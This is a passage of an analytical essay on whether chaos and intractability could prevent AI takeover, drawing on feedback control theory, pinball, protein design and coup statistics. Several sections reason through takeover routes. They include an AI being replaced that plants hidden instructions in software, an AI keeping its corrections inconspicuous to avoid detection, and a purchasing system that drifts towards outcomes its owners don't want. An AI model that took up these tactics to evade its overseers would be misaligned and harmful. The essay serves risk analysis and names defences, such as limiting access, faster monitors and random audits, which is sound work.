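Forecasters can still predict a lot about a chaotic system after they have lost track of its exact state. For example, London will almost certainly be warmer next July than next January. In the number-doubling example, no one can know the value after 1,000 steps, but for almost every starting number, the values will be below one half about half of the time. Similarly, a physicist who cannot predict one pinball's path can calculate what share of many launched balls will still be among the disks after each bounce. Averages and probability distributions like these often depend very little on the starting state, so errors in measuring it have little effect on them.

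Some parts of a system also change more slowly than others. The ocean holds its heat for months and influences the air above it, so some features of the weather can be predicted much further ahead than individual storms. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) presents a model that forecasts only these slow components, from two weeks to two months ahead, and ignores the details that chaos has made unpredictable. It performed about as well as the leading physical system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and did better on several measures at five to six weeks. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) reports similar skill from a model that learned slow patterns from 10,000 years of simulated climate. Extra computing power did improve long-range forecasts here, because the simulations revealed statistics that the real weather record, which covers only a few decades, is too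 short to show.

Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are predictable and that a superintelligence might predict them better than people do. But they argue that the statistics of some other systems are harder to predict. In a non-stationary system, the statistics themselves change unpredictably, as if the odds on a roulette wheel changed from night to night. A multistable system can settle into several quite different patterns of behaviour depending on how it starts. A planet, for instance, might end up frozen or temperate, and an average over both climates would describe neither. In such cases a forecaster may be unable to predict even the probabilities.

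This is a fair limit on what statistics can do, but these systems still have some regularities. Heninger and Johnson mention that turbulent fluids divide their energy among large and small eddies in a regular way, and they think a superintelligence could find patterns that humans have missed. A multistable system can be quite predictable once an observer knows which pattern it has settled into. Finding out whether economies or governments are non-stationary in the relevant sense requires empirical evidence, because it can't be derived from the mathematics of chaos.

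### From prediction to skill

Heninger and Johnson conclude that some abilities have ceilings that even unlimited intelligence could not exceed. They argue that if a system is proven to be chaotic, it offers diminishing returns to intelligence. No agent can reliably make most long-range predictions about such a system, and intelligence is much less useful when it doesn't give an agent better predictions to plan with. They don't claim that intelligence becomes useless or that chaos makes an AI takeover impossible.

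The claim about prediction holds wherever the system is chaotic and the forecast reaches past its horizon. It gives premise 2 of the hardness argument its firmest support, because the obstacle there applies to any intelligence. Heninger also argues that a pinball player who cannot predict the ball cannot plan a strategy that works consistently, so there is a limit to how well anyone can play. However, his calculation describes a ball that nobody touches after the launch. A real player has flippers, and Heninger observes that experts keep the ball away from the chaotic parts of the board. Gwern, responding to *You can't predict a game of pinball*, the LessWrong version of the calculation, calls the step from unpredictability to a limit on skill a non sequitur. Heninger and Johnson also need premise 3, that control requires prediction, to reach a conclusion about what a superintelligence could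 achieve.

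## Controlling what cannot be predicted

A driver on a windy motorway cannot predict the gusts she will meet, but she stays in her lane by steering back whenever she notices the car drifting. If she had to plan every turn of the wheel before setting off and then drive blindfolded, she would leave the road within seconds.

Premise 3 of the hardness argument, that an agent cannot steer what it cannot predict, is true of a blindfolded driver, who has to follow a plan fixed in advance (open-loop control). An ordinary driver uses feedback, observing the result of each action and correcting the next one. Chaos quickly ruins fixed plans, but how much it limits an agent with feedback depends on how often the agent can observe the system and how large a correction it can make.

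### A ball that strays fivefold

Suppose a ball should travel along a line, and at every step its distance from the line becomes five times as large, as in Heninger's pinball calculation. Once per step, a player may move the ball sideways. If the ball is a distance x from the line and the player moves it back by u, then at the next step its distance is

xₙ₊₁ = 5 × (xₙ − uₙ)

The player loses if the ball strays more than 20 mm from the line. If the ball starts 1 mm off the line and nobody touches it, it is 5 mm off after one step and 25 mm off after two, which is past the limit.

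Now the player gets an instrument that measures the ball's position to within 1 mm, and at every step she moves the ball back by the measured distance. Because the measurement may be off by up to 1 mm, the ball ends up within 1 mm of the line. By the next step this error has grown to at most 5 mm, and she measures again and moves the ball back to within 1 mm. The ball therefore never strays more than 5 mm from the line, however long the game lasts.

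To get through 100 steps with a fixed plan, the player would need to know the starting position to about 10⁻⁷² metres, a physically meaningless precision, and nothing could disturb the ball on the way. With feedback she needs only a ruler, because the same growth of errors that ruins the fixed plan enlarges each unmeasurably small deviation until she can measure it. Although nobody can predict which corrections she will make at step 100, anyone can predict that the ball will be within 5 mm of the line.

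Prediction still matters between corrections. If the player can look only at every third step, her leftover error of 1 mm grows to 5, then 25, then 125 mm, and she loses the ball. She can compensate with a better instrument, but only up to a point:

| Steps between corrections | Measurement error that keeps the ball within 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 mm |
| 2 | 0.8 mm |
| 3 | 0.16 mm |
| 5 | 0.0064 mm |
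| 10 | 0.000002 mm |

With ten steps between corrections, she needs to measure to about two nanometres, and she has almost the same problem as with the fixed plan. So premise 3 is false as stated, but a weaker version is true. To steer something, an agent must be able to predict it as far ahead as the next chance to correct. That may be ten years for a government reforming its schools, but it is only a fraction of a second for a driver.

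### The price of control

The data-rate theorem gives how much information feedback control needs. If every step multiplies errors by a factor a, the controller needs more than log₂ a bits of observation per step on average, and no control method works with fewer. For the ball, this threshold is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits per step. The early versions of the theorem covered systems without random disturbances, and *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates* (Nair and Evans, 2005) extended it to systems that have them.

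Suppose the player knows only that the ball is somewhere in an interval. One step stretches that interval fivefold. A message that distinguishes five cases cuts it into five parts, which offsets the stretching but leaves no margin for disturbances. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, proved that the number of possible messages the controller needs is the next whole number above a, which is six when a is 5. If bumps in the board move the ball by up to 1 mm per step, six messages hold it within 6 mm, because dividing 6 mm by six and stretching the result fivefold gives 5 mm, and the bump adds 1 mm. With five messages, the interval widens by 1 mm on each side at every step, until the player loses the ball. Three yes-or-no answers per step allow eight messages, more than the six required.

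The number log₂ 5 is the Lyapunov exponent λ from the previous section, measured in bits. It determines both how quickly a forecast fails and how much a controller must observe. Forecasting one step further ahead requires a measurement five times as precise, whereas an agent that can keep observing the system needs the same 2.3 bits for each extra step of control.

Tatikonda and Mitter proved a version of the theorem for systems with many variables, in which the bits needed for all the unstable directions add up. If the errors in a thousand independent quantities each doubled every day, a controller would need a little over a thousand bits a day to keep them all within bounds, which a slow internet connection can carry in less than a second. Measuring and adjusting every quantity that matters is harder than transmitting the bits.

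The theorem gives a minimum, and real systems can need more information. It assumes a linear system, in which errors grow by the same factor everywhere. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) emphasises that for nonlinear systems, holding the state near a point, keeping it inside a region, and bringing it under control from any starting state are different problems. Unreliable messages also make control harder. According to *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, a noisy channel must meet a stricter standard of reliability than the usual measure of its capacity. A false report does more damage the longer it goes uncorrected, because the ball moves five times further away at each step, so the controller must be increasingly certain about older observations.

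Control also requires enough force. A player who can move the ball by 4 mm can only just control it, because she can bring a 5 mm deviation back to 1 mm. If she can move it by only 2 mm, she loses control once the deviation exceeds 2.5 mm. From 3 mm, her best push leaves 1 mm, which grows to 5 mm. Her next push reduces that to 3 mm, which grows to 15 mm, and even if she pushes again, the deviation then grows to 65 mm. A more intelligent player with the same 2 mm push would do no better from 3 mm. She could do better only by noticing the deviation earlier, while 2 mm was still enough.

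### Steering with small nudges

Around 1950 the mathematician John von Neumann gave a talk at Princeton about using computers to master the weather. The physicist Freeman Dyson later summarized it as "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." These words are Dyson's recollection, according to Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes*, although people usually attribute them to von Neumann. Gwern quotes a version of them against the hardness argument and says in a footnote that it is unclear whether von Neumann said exactly this.

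Dyson thought von Neumann was wrong. In *Infinite in All Directions*, the 1988 book that contains the remark, he argues that chaotic motions generally cannot be predicted or controlled, since a small push usually just turns one chaotic motion into another. Nobody has steered a hurricane, so the history of weather control supports him.

Two years after Dyson's book, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a method that does stabilise some chaotic systems with small pushes. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) explains that a chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable periodic orbits, which are motions that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed them, just as a perfectly balanced pencil would stay on its tip. The system eventually comes close to each of these orbits. The controller picks one, waits until the system is near it, and then slightly changes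 something it can adjust, such as a voltage, to move the system back towards the orbit. It repeats this on every pass. Because the orbit already exists, the controller only has to cancel small deviations from it, and the pushes get smaller as the deviations shrink.

*Persistence of Li-Yorke chaos in systems with relay* (2017) applies the method to the logistic map, an equation in which a number x between 0 and 1 becomes μx(1 − x) at the next step. The equation can serve as a crude model of an insect population, where x is the population as a share of its maximum and μ is its growth rate. When μ is 3.9, the population changes chaotically, but at one size, 74.4% of the maximum, it would stay constant. If the population is a tenth of a percentage point above that size and nobody intervenes, the next generation will be almost two-tenths of a point below it, and the deviation will keep nearly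 doubling. If a manager instead raises the growth rate to 3.91 for one generation, the population lands within a thousandth of a point of the target.

This shows how little force control can take, but the manager has to know the equation, count the insects very accurately in each generation and be able to alter their growth rate. If he can change the growth rate by only 0.01, he also has to wait until the population happens to come within about a tenth of a point of the target, which typically takes hundreds of generations. If he could change it by ten times as much, he would wait about a tenth as long. *Nonlinear feedback for control of chaos* mentions occasional bursts in which noise throws the system far from the controlled orbit, after which he would have to start waiting again.

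Experimenters have used the method to stabilise a magnetoelastic ribbon, a diode circuit, a laser, a loop of convecting fluid and an oscillating chemical reaction. These are all small laboratory systems that the experimenter can measure and adjust. *Exogenous Versus Endogenous for Chaotic Business Cycles* (2015) applies the method to an economic model, and finds that controlling the one equation that generates the chaos is enough to make the linked systems regular as well. But the modeller wrote the equations of that model, whereas nobody knows the equations of an actual economy. It's also doubtful that a real economy has a single source of instability that someone could adjust.

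Some unstable systems can be controlled without observing them. An upside-down pendulum normally falls over, but it stays upright if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough, as the physicist Pyotr Kapitza explained in 1951. For a weight on a light 20 cm rod, with a pivot that moves 1 cm either side of its middle position, about 32 vibrations a second are enough. The vibration makes small errors shrink by themselves, so the motor doesn't need to measure the pendulum or predict its motion. An agent that can redesign its surroundings, for example by rewriting a company's procedures so that every decision passes through it, might also be able to control them without predicting them.

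A tokamak is a fusion machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnets. The plasma is so unstable that it can hit the wall within milliseconds, so control systems adjust the magnets thousands of times a second. Gwern uses this example in a comment on Heninger's pinball article and points out that these systems are very fast but not especially smart. He concludes that fast control, good prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another. The table above supports this for speed and precision, but it also shows how soon precision stops making up for slow feedback. Even with fast feedback, plasmas in tokamaks sometimes escape control and damage the machine.

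Gwern describes a robot hand from the Ishikawa laboratory in Tokyo that wins at rock-paper-scissors by reacting to its opponent's move. It watches the opponent's hand through a high-speed camera, recognises the shape as the fingers begin to form it, and makes the winning shape so quickly that the two hands seem to move together. The robot forecasts only a few hundredths of a second ahead, which is enough to beat players whose choices are hard to predict any earlier, or impossible to predict if they choose at random.

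### How experts play pinball

Heninger concedes that expert pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the board. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. In a footnote, he calls the result "a pretty boring game" and guesses that designers make some ramps release extra balls to bring the chaos back.

Heninger thinks his conclusion still holds despite this, because the players have improved only where the world is more predictable. Gwern thinks this refutes it, because the players do extremely well without predicting the chaos at all. He adds that experts can keep a ball in play until they are too tired to continue.

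Gwern is right about the score, which is what a pinball player cares about. Heninger proved that nobody can launch a ball precisely enough to keep it among the three disks for 50 bounces, but tournaments don't award points for that. His argument would matter if players could score only through the chaotic region, and he gives no reason to think so.

But Gwern overstates his case when he says that a system that is very sensitive at some points must be very insensitive at others, so that a controller can concentrate on avoiding the sensitive ones. That is true of pinball, with its flippers and ramps, but not of every chaotic system. In the number-doubling example from the previous section, errors double at every step from every starting point, so there is no calm region to retreat to, though a controller could still manage the system by correcting constantly. An opponent who designs the system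 can also remove a calm region after seeing a controller exploit it. The extra balls in pinball are a mild example.

### Why short forecasts are often enough

A driver can easily correct a drift by turning the wheel, but many corrections are expensive. A company that builds a factory and then finds that demand has fallen can't just undo the decision. It would seem to need long-range forecasts, and to be in trouble if those are impossible.

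The economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen tested this intuition in *Prediction: The Long and the Short of It* (2021). They argue that people often confuse being uncertain about the long run with needing to predict it. In their model, an agent makes a choice in every period and does worse the further that choice is from what current conditions require. The agent also incurs a penalty for changing its choice. The penalty grows with the square of the change, so it is larger for one big adjustment than for several small ones that add up to it. This favours long-range forecasts, because an early warning lets the agent adjust gradually.

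The agent receives new forecasts every period, for one period ahead, two periods ahead and so on. Millner and Heyen suppose that it can divide a fixed total amount of accuracy among these distances. If they treat each forecast as the only one, long-range accuracy is often the most valuable, since the agent knows least about the distant future. The result reverses once they account for later forecasts, because a short-range forecast will cover each distant period when it gets close. In the examples in their 2018 working paper, the agent puts most of its accuracy into forecasts one to four periods ahead and hardly any into forecasts beyond ten, even when adjustment costs are very high.

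This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would need to foresee the course of history to gain power over it. It would instead need to make repeated short-range predictions. But Millner and Heyen note that their result doesn't apply to one-shot decisions. The American Economic Association's summary of the article gives the example of farmers, who choose a crop at the start of the season and can't change it when the weather turns out badly. The model also assumes that the environment changes independently of what the agent does, so Millner and Heyen think it suits individuals and firms better than very large actors, whose own actions change the uncertainties they face. An AI close to taking over would be a very large actor, and people would be reacting to it.

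Another limit is that the model treats a mistake as a loss in one period, after which the agent can always choose again. In a struggle for power, one mistake may be final, because an AI can't adjust in the next period if its operators discover what it is doing and shut it down. The agent can learn only from errors it survives, so it still needs foresight to avoid fatal ones.

### Delay and lost access

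A controller can use feedback only while it can still observe the system and act on it. Suppose an AI that is about to be replaced by a newer model plants hidden instructions in a piece of software. Once it has been replaced, it can't repair the plan if something unexpected happens, such as an engineer rewriting the program for unrelated reasons. An AI has the same problem if it gets one conversation with one official and hopes that the effects will spread through a government. The limits on prediction apply in full to plans of this kind.

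Late information can make control fail, just as missing information can. If the player in the ball example gets each measurement one step late, she can estimate where the ball is now, but her 1 mm error has grown to 5 mm by the time she acts. The ball then strays up to 25 mm, and she loses. With a two-step delay, it strays up to 125 mm. Someone who doesn't allow for the delay can do worse than someone who does nothing. For example, if a shower takes half a minute to respond to the tap, an impatient person turns the tap too far one way and then too far the other, so the water alternates between freezing and scalding.

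Many important effects in politics and economics take years to appear. Changes in interest rates take a year or two to have their full effect on prices. An agent that tried to shape a country's politics by influencing its school textbooks would wait more than a decade for the first pupils to vote, and by then it would be very hard to separate the effect of the textbooks from other influences. An intelligent agent can shorten the delay by watching early signs such as opinion polls, orders and share prices, and a more intelligent one would presumably choose better signs. However, these signs help only to the extent that they predict the final outcome, and the agent can't check that until the outcome arrives, however fast it thinks.

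On the other hand, errors often grow slowly in systems where feedback is slow. If errors take years to double, a controller that checks once a month has plenty of time to correct them. Control depends on how long the delay is compared with the time errors take to grow, and for most social systems nobody has measured either very well. The difficult cases combine slow feedback with sudden change, such as a bank run or a war after years of calm.

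Even a good controller occasionally loses track of the system, so Kostina and colleagues designed theirs to recover. From time to time it checks whether an unusually large disturbance has pushed the system outside the expected range. If so, it stops correcting and searches ever wider intervals until it finds the system again. They proved that it recovers well enough to keep the average size of the deviation bounded. This works because the state in their equation can move any distance away and still return. The guarantee doesn't carry over to a bid for power, because a conspirator who is discovered can't recover in this way.

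### Being noticed, and being opposed

Each correction leaves traces, so an AI that intends to stay hidden faces a trade-off that the driver doesn't. Correcting often gives people more opportunities to notice, but if the AI corrects seldom, its errors grow until it has to make a large correction, which is more conspicuous. For instance, if each message it sent to an accomplice had an independent 1% chance of coming to light, the chance that at least one of a hundred messages would do so is about 63%. Small, precise nudges like those Ott, Grebogi and Yorke use might escape notice, but they require accurate knowledge of the system and a long wait for the right moment.

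Secrecy matters less for an AI whose job is to make corrections. Nobody would be suspicious if a system that runs a company's purchasing changed its orders every hour. Its owners would already have given it all the access, observations and means to act that feedback requires. A series of adjustments that each look routine could move the system gradually towards outcomes its owners don't want.

Suppose a second player wants to keep the ball on the line, and measures its position to within 1 mm and corrects it at every step. The first player now wants to knock the ball off the board, and moves it 1 mm away from the line after each correction. The ball is then at most 2 mm off the line, which grows to 10 mm by the next step, when the second player brings it back to within 1 mm. The same 1 mm nudge would have lost the ball in two steps without a second player, but now it has no lasting effect.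 To win, the first player has to push the ball more than 3 mm at once, so that it passes 2 cm before the second player can respond, or stop the second player from seeing or acting.

A tiny intervention has a large effect only if nobody corrects it while it is still small. This is the best reply to the idea that a superintelligence could exploit chaos by finding the one tiny intervention that changes everything. Societies are full of people who correct deviations without understanding what caused them. If a shop's supplier fails to deliver, the manager phones another one, whether the cause was a storm, a strike or an AI. Doing so takes little intelligence. A rival who notices and corrects deviations quickly can cancel the nudges of a far cleverer opponent, just as a thermostat cancels the effect of an open window until the draught is too strong for the heating.

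The rival can also make itself unpredictable. For example, an auditor can choose inspection dates by rolling dice, which takes almost no effort and makes it impossible for anyone to plan around them.

How much protection this gives depends on which side can observe and respond faster. Many human institutions are slow. Auditors may visit once a year and voters choose a government every four or five, while an AI can read a reply and respond to it in seconds. In computer networks and financial markets, this could let an AI react to people's moves the way the rock-paper-scissors robot reacts to a player's hand. But defenders can automate too, and a simple program that cuts off a server when it detects unusual traffic may react as fast as any AI. In the physical world, an AI often has to wait for people and machines to carry out its decisions, so thinking fast helps it less. Defenders also have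 an easier task in one respect, because they only have to keep things roughly as they are, whereas an agent that wants a particular outcome has to bring it about and maintain it. If the AI already runs the systems in question, it has that advantage, and the people trying to take back control have the harder task.

### When feedback replaces foresight

Feedback can replace long-range prediction if an agent sees the results of its actions before errors grow too large for it to correct, remains able to act on what it sees, and can survive its mistakes. Its opponents must also be slower or weaker than it is, at least in the areas that matter. If any of these conditions fails, the agent needs long-range prediction again, which chaos and complexity limit.

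The boxed AI that tries to change the world with one sentence to its guard fails nearly all of these conditions, because it makes a single move and can't correct what follows. An AI that thousands of companies and ministries use every day, with permission to act and daily reports on the results, is in a much stronger position, although the world around it is no more predictable. The two differ in what people let them see and do. To make unpredictability work in their favour, engineers therefore have to limit an AI's access, delay or check its corrections, and keep monitors that react faster than it can.

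## Reaching a goal without solving every hard problem on the way

Premise 1 of the hardness argument is that taking control from humanity requires solving certain problems. The premise is false if an AI can take control in even one way that avoids those problems. To defend it, one has to show that every way of taking control involves solving them, and proving that the problems are hard doesn't show this.

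Takeover is impossible only if every plan for it contains an intractable subproblem. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay made a similar point, saying that Barak and Edelman would have to argue that no long-range strategy could give an AI a significant advantage. That is too much to ask of them, since they claim only that their view is more likely to be true than false, but it is fair to ask of Adams, who expects naturally occurring hard problems to confine AIs.

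Longer lists of hard problems therefore add little support to the argument that intractability protects against takeover. In a discussion of Gwern's essay, lazygraduatestudent, a commenter who studies complexity theory, thinks that AIs may never predict chaotic systems really well but that an AI could still kill everyone. The commenter's example of a hard problem that can be avoided is working out who wins a game of Go from a randomly chosen position. A Go player never has to do that, because she starts from an empty board and can steer towards simple positions when she is ahead.

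A plan that is easy to carry out can still be hard to find. Anyone can open a safe in seconds by dialling the right six digits, but a thief who doesn't know them may have to try a million combinations. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) cites a proof that finding the best plan in a world the agent can only partly observe is at least as hard as any problem in NP, and probably harder. But that result concerns the best plan in the worst case, and an agent seeking power would settle for any plan that worked. People who start companies or political campaigns combine methods that have worked before instead of searching through all possible plans. Workable plans for a takeover might still be as rare as the right combination to a safe, but complexity theory doesn't establish whether they are.

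### Choosing an easier problem

In *Molecular engineering*, K. Eric Drexler (1981) proposed building molecular machines out of newly designed proteins. Chemists at the time could not predict the shape of a natural protein from its sequence of amino acids. Drexler argued that engineers could design proteins without solving that problem, because a scientist wants to predict the shape of every natural protein, whereas an engineer needs only some proteins that work and can choose ones that fold predictably.

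Drexler also explained why the shapes of natural proteins are hard to predict. Most random mutations don't make a protein's shape more stable, and natural selection removes the destabilising ones only when the protein starts to fail in the cell. Natural proteins therefore drift towards being barely stable. They fold readily enough for life, but evolution doesn't favour sequences whose shape a chemist could easily work out.

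A designer working with a chain of 1,000 amino acids, each one of 20 kinds, can choose from about 10¹³⁰⁰ sequences. Even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, 10⁶⁰⁰ would be usable. An engineer testing sequences at random would still never find one of them. She needs rules that lead her to the predictable ones, and Drexler suggested some, such as placing electrically charged and water-repelling parts where they would hold the intended shape together. RPI's *Protein folding and design and protein-protein docking* (2020), a set of lecture slides, adds that many different sequences fold into the same shape, so the designer has many right answers, while someone predicting the shape of a given sequence has only one.

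Drexler was right that protein design would come before the prediction of natural protein shapes. David Baker's group designed a protein with a shape unknown in nature in 2003, 17 years before AlphaFold successfully predicted the shapes of natural ones. Drexler's fallback, if protein design proved intractable, was to build with some other chain molecule that coils predictably. He argued that each step of his plan could be done in many ways, so denying that the plan was feasible would seem to require a general principle that ruled them all out.

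The later steps of Drexler's plan have gone less well. He expected protein machines to build a second generation of tougher machines, which could then make most structures of technological interest. After 45 years, nobody has built the second generation. No theorem forbids it, but that doesn't show the plan will work, and getting around one hard problem can lead to a long series of ordinary ones.

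Agents can also make a problem easier by changing their surroundings. Gwern gives the example of warehouse robots, which drive less well than people but manage because their owners put lines or barcodes on the floor. AI Impacts suggests that any intelligent being that designs or plans things will tend to reduce chaos, because predictable things are easier to plan with. It compares this to how planned farms and cities are usually simpler than unplanned ones.

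The agent loses this advantage when an opponent chooses the problem, as a cipher's designer does. Even then, the problem blocks only one route to the goal. Gwern cites the documents Edward Snowden leaked, which show that the US National Security Agency mostly bypassed ciphers instead of breaking them.

### Does the argument prove too much?

In simplified form, the chaos argument is that achieving goals requires planning, planning requires prediction, and chaos is common and prevents prediction, so a superintelligence is impossible. The LessWrong post that replies to it objects that the same reasoning would rule out humans, who exist and have gained control of most of their environment. Humans built roofs and grain stores that work in almost any weather, though they never learned to forecast the weather a month ahead.

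Gwern makes the same objection in a parable about two worms with 302 neurons each. One speculates about creatures with far more neurons. The other replies that finding the best way through a maze is exponentially difficult, so extra neurons would bring hardly any benefit and require a lot more food. A week later, builders flatten the worms' compost heap to make room for houses. Gwern also observes that humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats and that each additional neuron presumably added less than the one before, yet these diminishing returns didn't stop humans from driving other species to extinction.

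A proponent of the hardness argument could answer that humans have already found the regularities worth finding, and only chaos is left. According to the LessWrong post, this is the central question, and the claim would be very hard to establish. A defender would have to allow for the large amount of further progress people expect from humanity, while ruling out every way of avoiding or altering a chaotic system.

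The objection works well against the claim that takeover is impossible, but less well against Heninger and Johnson's more modest claim that some abilities have low ceilings. Humans also took thousands of years to gain control of nature, survived many mistakes, and faced animals that couldn't organise against them. An AI would face people who notice what it is doing and respond.

Coups are a closer parallel. By political scientists' counts, about half of the coup attempts since 1950 have succeeded, although the plotters couldn't forecast politics any better than the governments they overthrew. This shows that unpredictable politics gives a government little protection from people it has already trusted with armed force. It doesn't show that an AI could gain power permanently, because most plotters already commanded soldiers or held office, and other people often removed them later.

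### The burden of showing a route

There may be no feasible route to AI takeover even if nobody has proved that every route is closed. According to the LessWrong post, there is no principled reason to assume that little regularity is left to discover, but this doesn't justify assuming that there is plenty of the kind that would help an AI take over. Someone who predicts a takeover has to describe a route and explain why each part of it is feasible.

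*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that computation alone is unlikely to give an AI the near-omniscient power that existential-risk scenarios assume. Collecting meaningful data takes effort in the physical world, and the paper holds that no AI could do this by itself. This is a good objection to scenarios where an AI deduces everything it needs on an isolated computer. It is weaker against an AI that people have connected to laboratories and company records, because people are already collecting the data for it.

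Routes that depend on new technology run into delays. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) simulates agents that have to find productive actions among useless ones. When the remaining tasks were easy, a superintelligent agent was 1.8 times as fast as a regular one. When 75% of the options were noise, it was 7.5 times as fast, mainly because the regular agent slowed down. The superintelligent agent took 13 steps, compared with 12 in the easy case. In the physical world, many of those steps would be experiments, because passive observation often can't decide between rival hypotheses, and a given experiment takes the same time whoever designs it. If each step took a month, the superintelligent agent would need over a year in the noisy case, and the regular agent about eight years.

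These figures come from an artificial environment, so they don't measure how fast a real AI could invent anything. The point about experiments doesn't depend on them. It also differs from the hardness argument, because a month-long experiment is slow but not intractable. The delay protects people only if they notice what is happening and use the time to stop it.

### How much foresight takeover stories need

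Accounts of AI takeover differ greatly in how much the AI would have to foresee. The story in which a boxed AI changes the world with one remark to its guard requires the most foresight. AI Impacts says that chaos theory makes this kind of argument "ridiculous", though it adds in a footnote that it found no written example of the story and knows it only from conversation. The criticism is right, but AI Impacts also says that the story isn't decisive for many people's views about AI risk.

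In both Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), an AI takes over mainly through better technology. Bostrom calls a lead large enough to dominate the world a "decisive strategic advantage", and the second book's chapter "We'd Lose" addresses the objection that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics. An AI that relied on technology would have to predict how its inventions behave, which is easier than predicting a society because engineers design machines to be predictable. It would have to predict people's reactions only until its lead was too large for those reactions to matter. How long that would take is disputed, and the need for experiments is a reason to expect it to take longer.

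In this literature, unpredictability is mostly a problem for humans. Yudkowsky has long used the example of a chess player who can't predict a far stronger opponent's moves but can confidently predict the result. The comparison is only partly fair, because the stronger chess player wins under fixed rules, on a board both players can see completely, and usually after millions of practice games. An AI attempting to take over would have none of these advantages.

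Barak and Edelman observe that several abilities Bostrom thinks an AI might develop, such as hacking and technology research, are engineering skills rather than leadership skills. They find this reassuring because they doubt that an AI would do much better than humans at long-term strategy. But a takeover through technology would depend mostly on engineering, which is where they expect AI to do best. They would answer that people will have AI engineers too.

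Some writers think AIs could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people. Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 blog post, that AIs with roughly human skills would threaten civilisation if they wanted to disempower humanity and were about as numerous as humans. In a comment on Heninger and Johnson's article, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes says he expects that it will eventually be possible to build an AI equivalent to 10 trillion unusually able people, each thinking 100 times as fast as a human, with trillions of robot bodies to control. Such an AI could do as much thinking as 125,000 copies of today's humanity. Byrnes accepts that it wouldn't be omniscient, but considers it clear proof that abilities far above the human level are possible.

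Accounts of this kind are compatible with every limit that chaos and complexity impose, because they don't require any single AI to predict better than a person. Copying makes large numbers of AIs plausible. As Gwern notes, training a champion Go player takes many years and a search among millions of children, while running another copy of a program like AlphaZero takes only another computer. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a response to Karnofsky, doubts that anyone could manage hundreds of millions of new workers who arrived within about a year, or that they would be useful in most parts of the economy. It still calls Karnofsky's conclusion plausible and argues that the conclusion doesn't depend on such large numbers. In any case, the AIs would have to run on somebody's computers and agree with one another well enough to act together. Failing to meet either requirement could stop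 them, but these are practical obstacles rather than intractable problems.

AIs need the least foresight when people hand over decisions to them one at a time. Jan Kulveit and his co-authors described this process in 2025 and called it gradual disempowerment. As AIs take over work and decisions, companies and governments depend less on people, and so have less reason to serve them. No AI has to plan this. Barak and Edelman doubt that sensible company boards would blindly trust an AI chief executive whose long-term strategy they couldn't evaluate. But a board wouldn't have to trust a long-term strategy if it handed over one function at a time and checked the results each time. It could hand over purchasing because the AI cut costs last quarter, then pricing, then hiring.

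People who hand over decisions one at a time can't tell which will be the last they could have reversed, and this unpredictability is part of the danger. It could also help, because a financial crash or a scandal might make people take decisions back while they still can. Nobody can predict whether such an event would come before they lost that ability, and the hardness argument gives no reason to expect that it would.

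### Twenty steps in a row

Plans with many steps are fragile even if no step is especially hard. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and the plan fails if any step does. It succeeds about 12% of the time, since 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. Barak and Edelman use similar arithmetic when they discuss how to train AIs: if every action might lead to a dead end, the chance of reaching a distant reward falls exponentially with the number of actions.

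If the agent can retry each failed step once without penalty, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 1% of the time. The plan then succeeds about 82% of the time. Allowing a retry therefore helps as much as raising the agent's skill until each step works 99% of the time on the first try.

Failure usually has consequences, however. Suppose each failed attempt has a 20% chance of ending the whole plan, for example because someone notices it. The agent then has a 0.9 chance of completing a step on the first try, and a 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.072 chance of failing without ending the plan and then succeeding on the second try. Its chance of completing each step is therefore 0.972, and its chance of completing all 20 steps is 0.972²⁰, or about 57%.

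| Plan | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 20 steps, no second attempts | 12% |
| 20 steps, one free second attempt at each | 82% |
| The same, but each failure has a 20% chance of ending the plan | 57% |
| The same, but each failure has a 50% chance of ending the plan | 32% |
| 5 steps, no second attempts | 59% |

The numbers are invented, but they show what the AI's chance of success depends on. The AI can improve that chance with greater foresight, or just as well with a plan that has fewer steps or more room for mistakes. People who want to prevent a takeover can lower it a lot by making failures more likely to be noticed, even if they can't make any step harder.

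Gwern uses a chess calculation to argue that a long contest favours the stronger side. By his figures, the best chess program of 2016 would have won about 94% of its games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and about 99.8% of five-game matches. The arithmetic is right, but the longer contest helps the program only because it can lose two games and still win the match. In a plan where every step has to succeed, a 94% chance at each step gives only a 73% chance of getting through five steps.

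### Why a second route may add little

An AI with several routes to power could try another if the first failed. If it had five independent routes, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is about 67%.

The routes probably wouldn't fail independently. They might all require the AI to control a large amount of money, for example. Suppose it has a 50% chance of getting the money, and each route then has a 40% chance of working. Each route still has a 20% chance of success overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 46%. If all five depended entirely on the same condition, they would be no more likely to produce a success than a single route.

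A failed attempt can also warn people. If each failure halved the next route's chance of success, from 20% to 10%, then 5% and so on, five routes would give a total chance of 34%, and further routes would raise it only to about 35%. This assumes that the AI survives its failures and that people respond to them. If people treat each failure as an isolated technical fault and fix only that, later routes stay almost as likely to succeed as the first.

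Different AIs may try different routes, and a clumsy attempt by a weaker system could warn people to close routes that a stronger one would have used. The hardness argument leaves out this source of safety, which depends on how people learn from accidents rather than on what any intelligence can compute.

### Would an uncertain AI take the risk?

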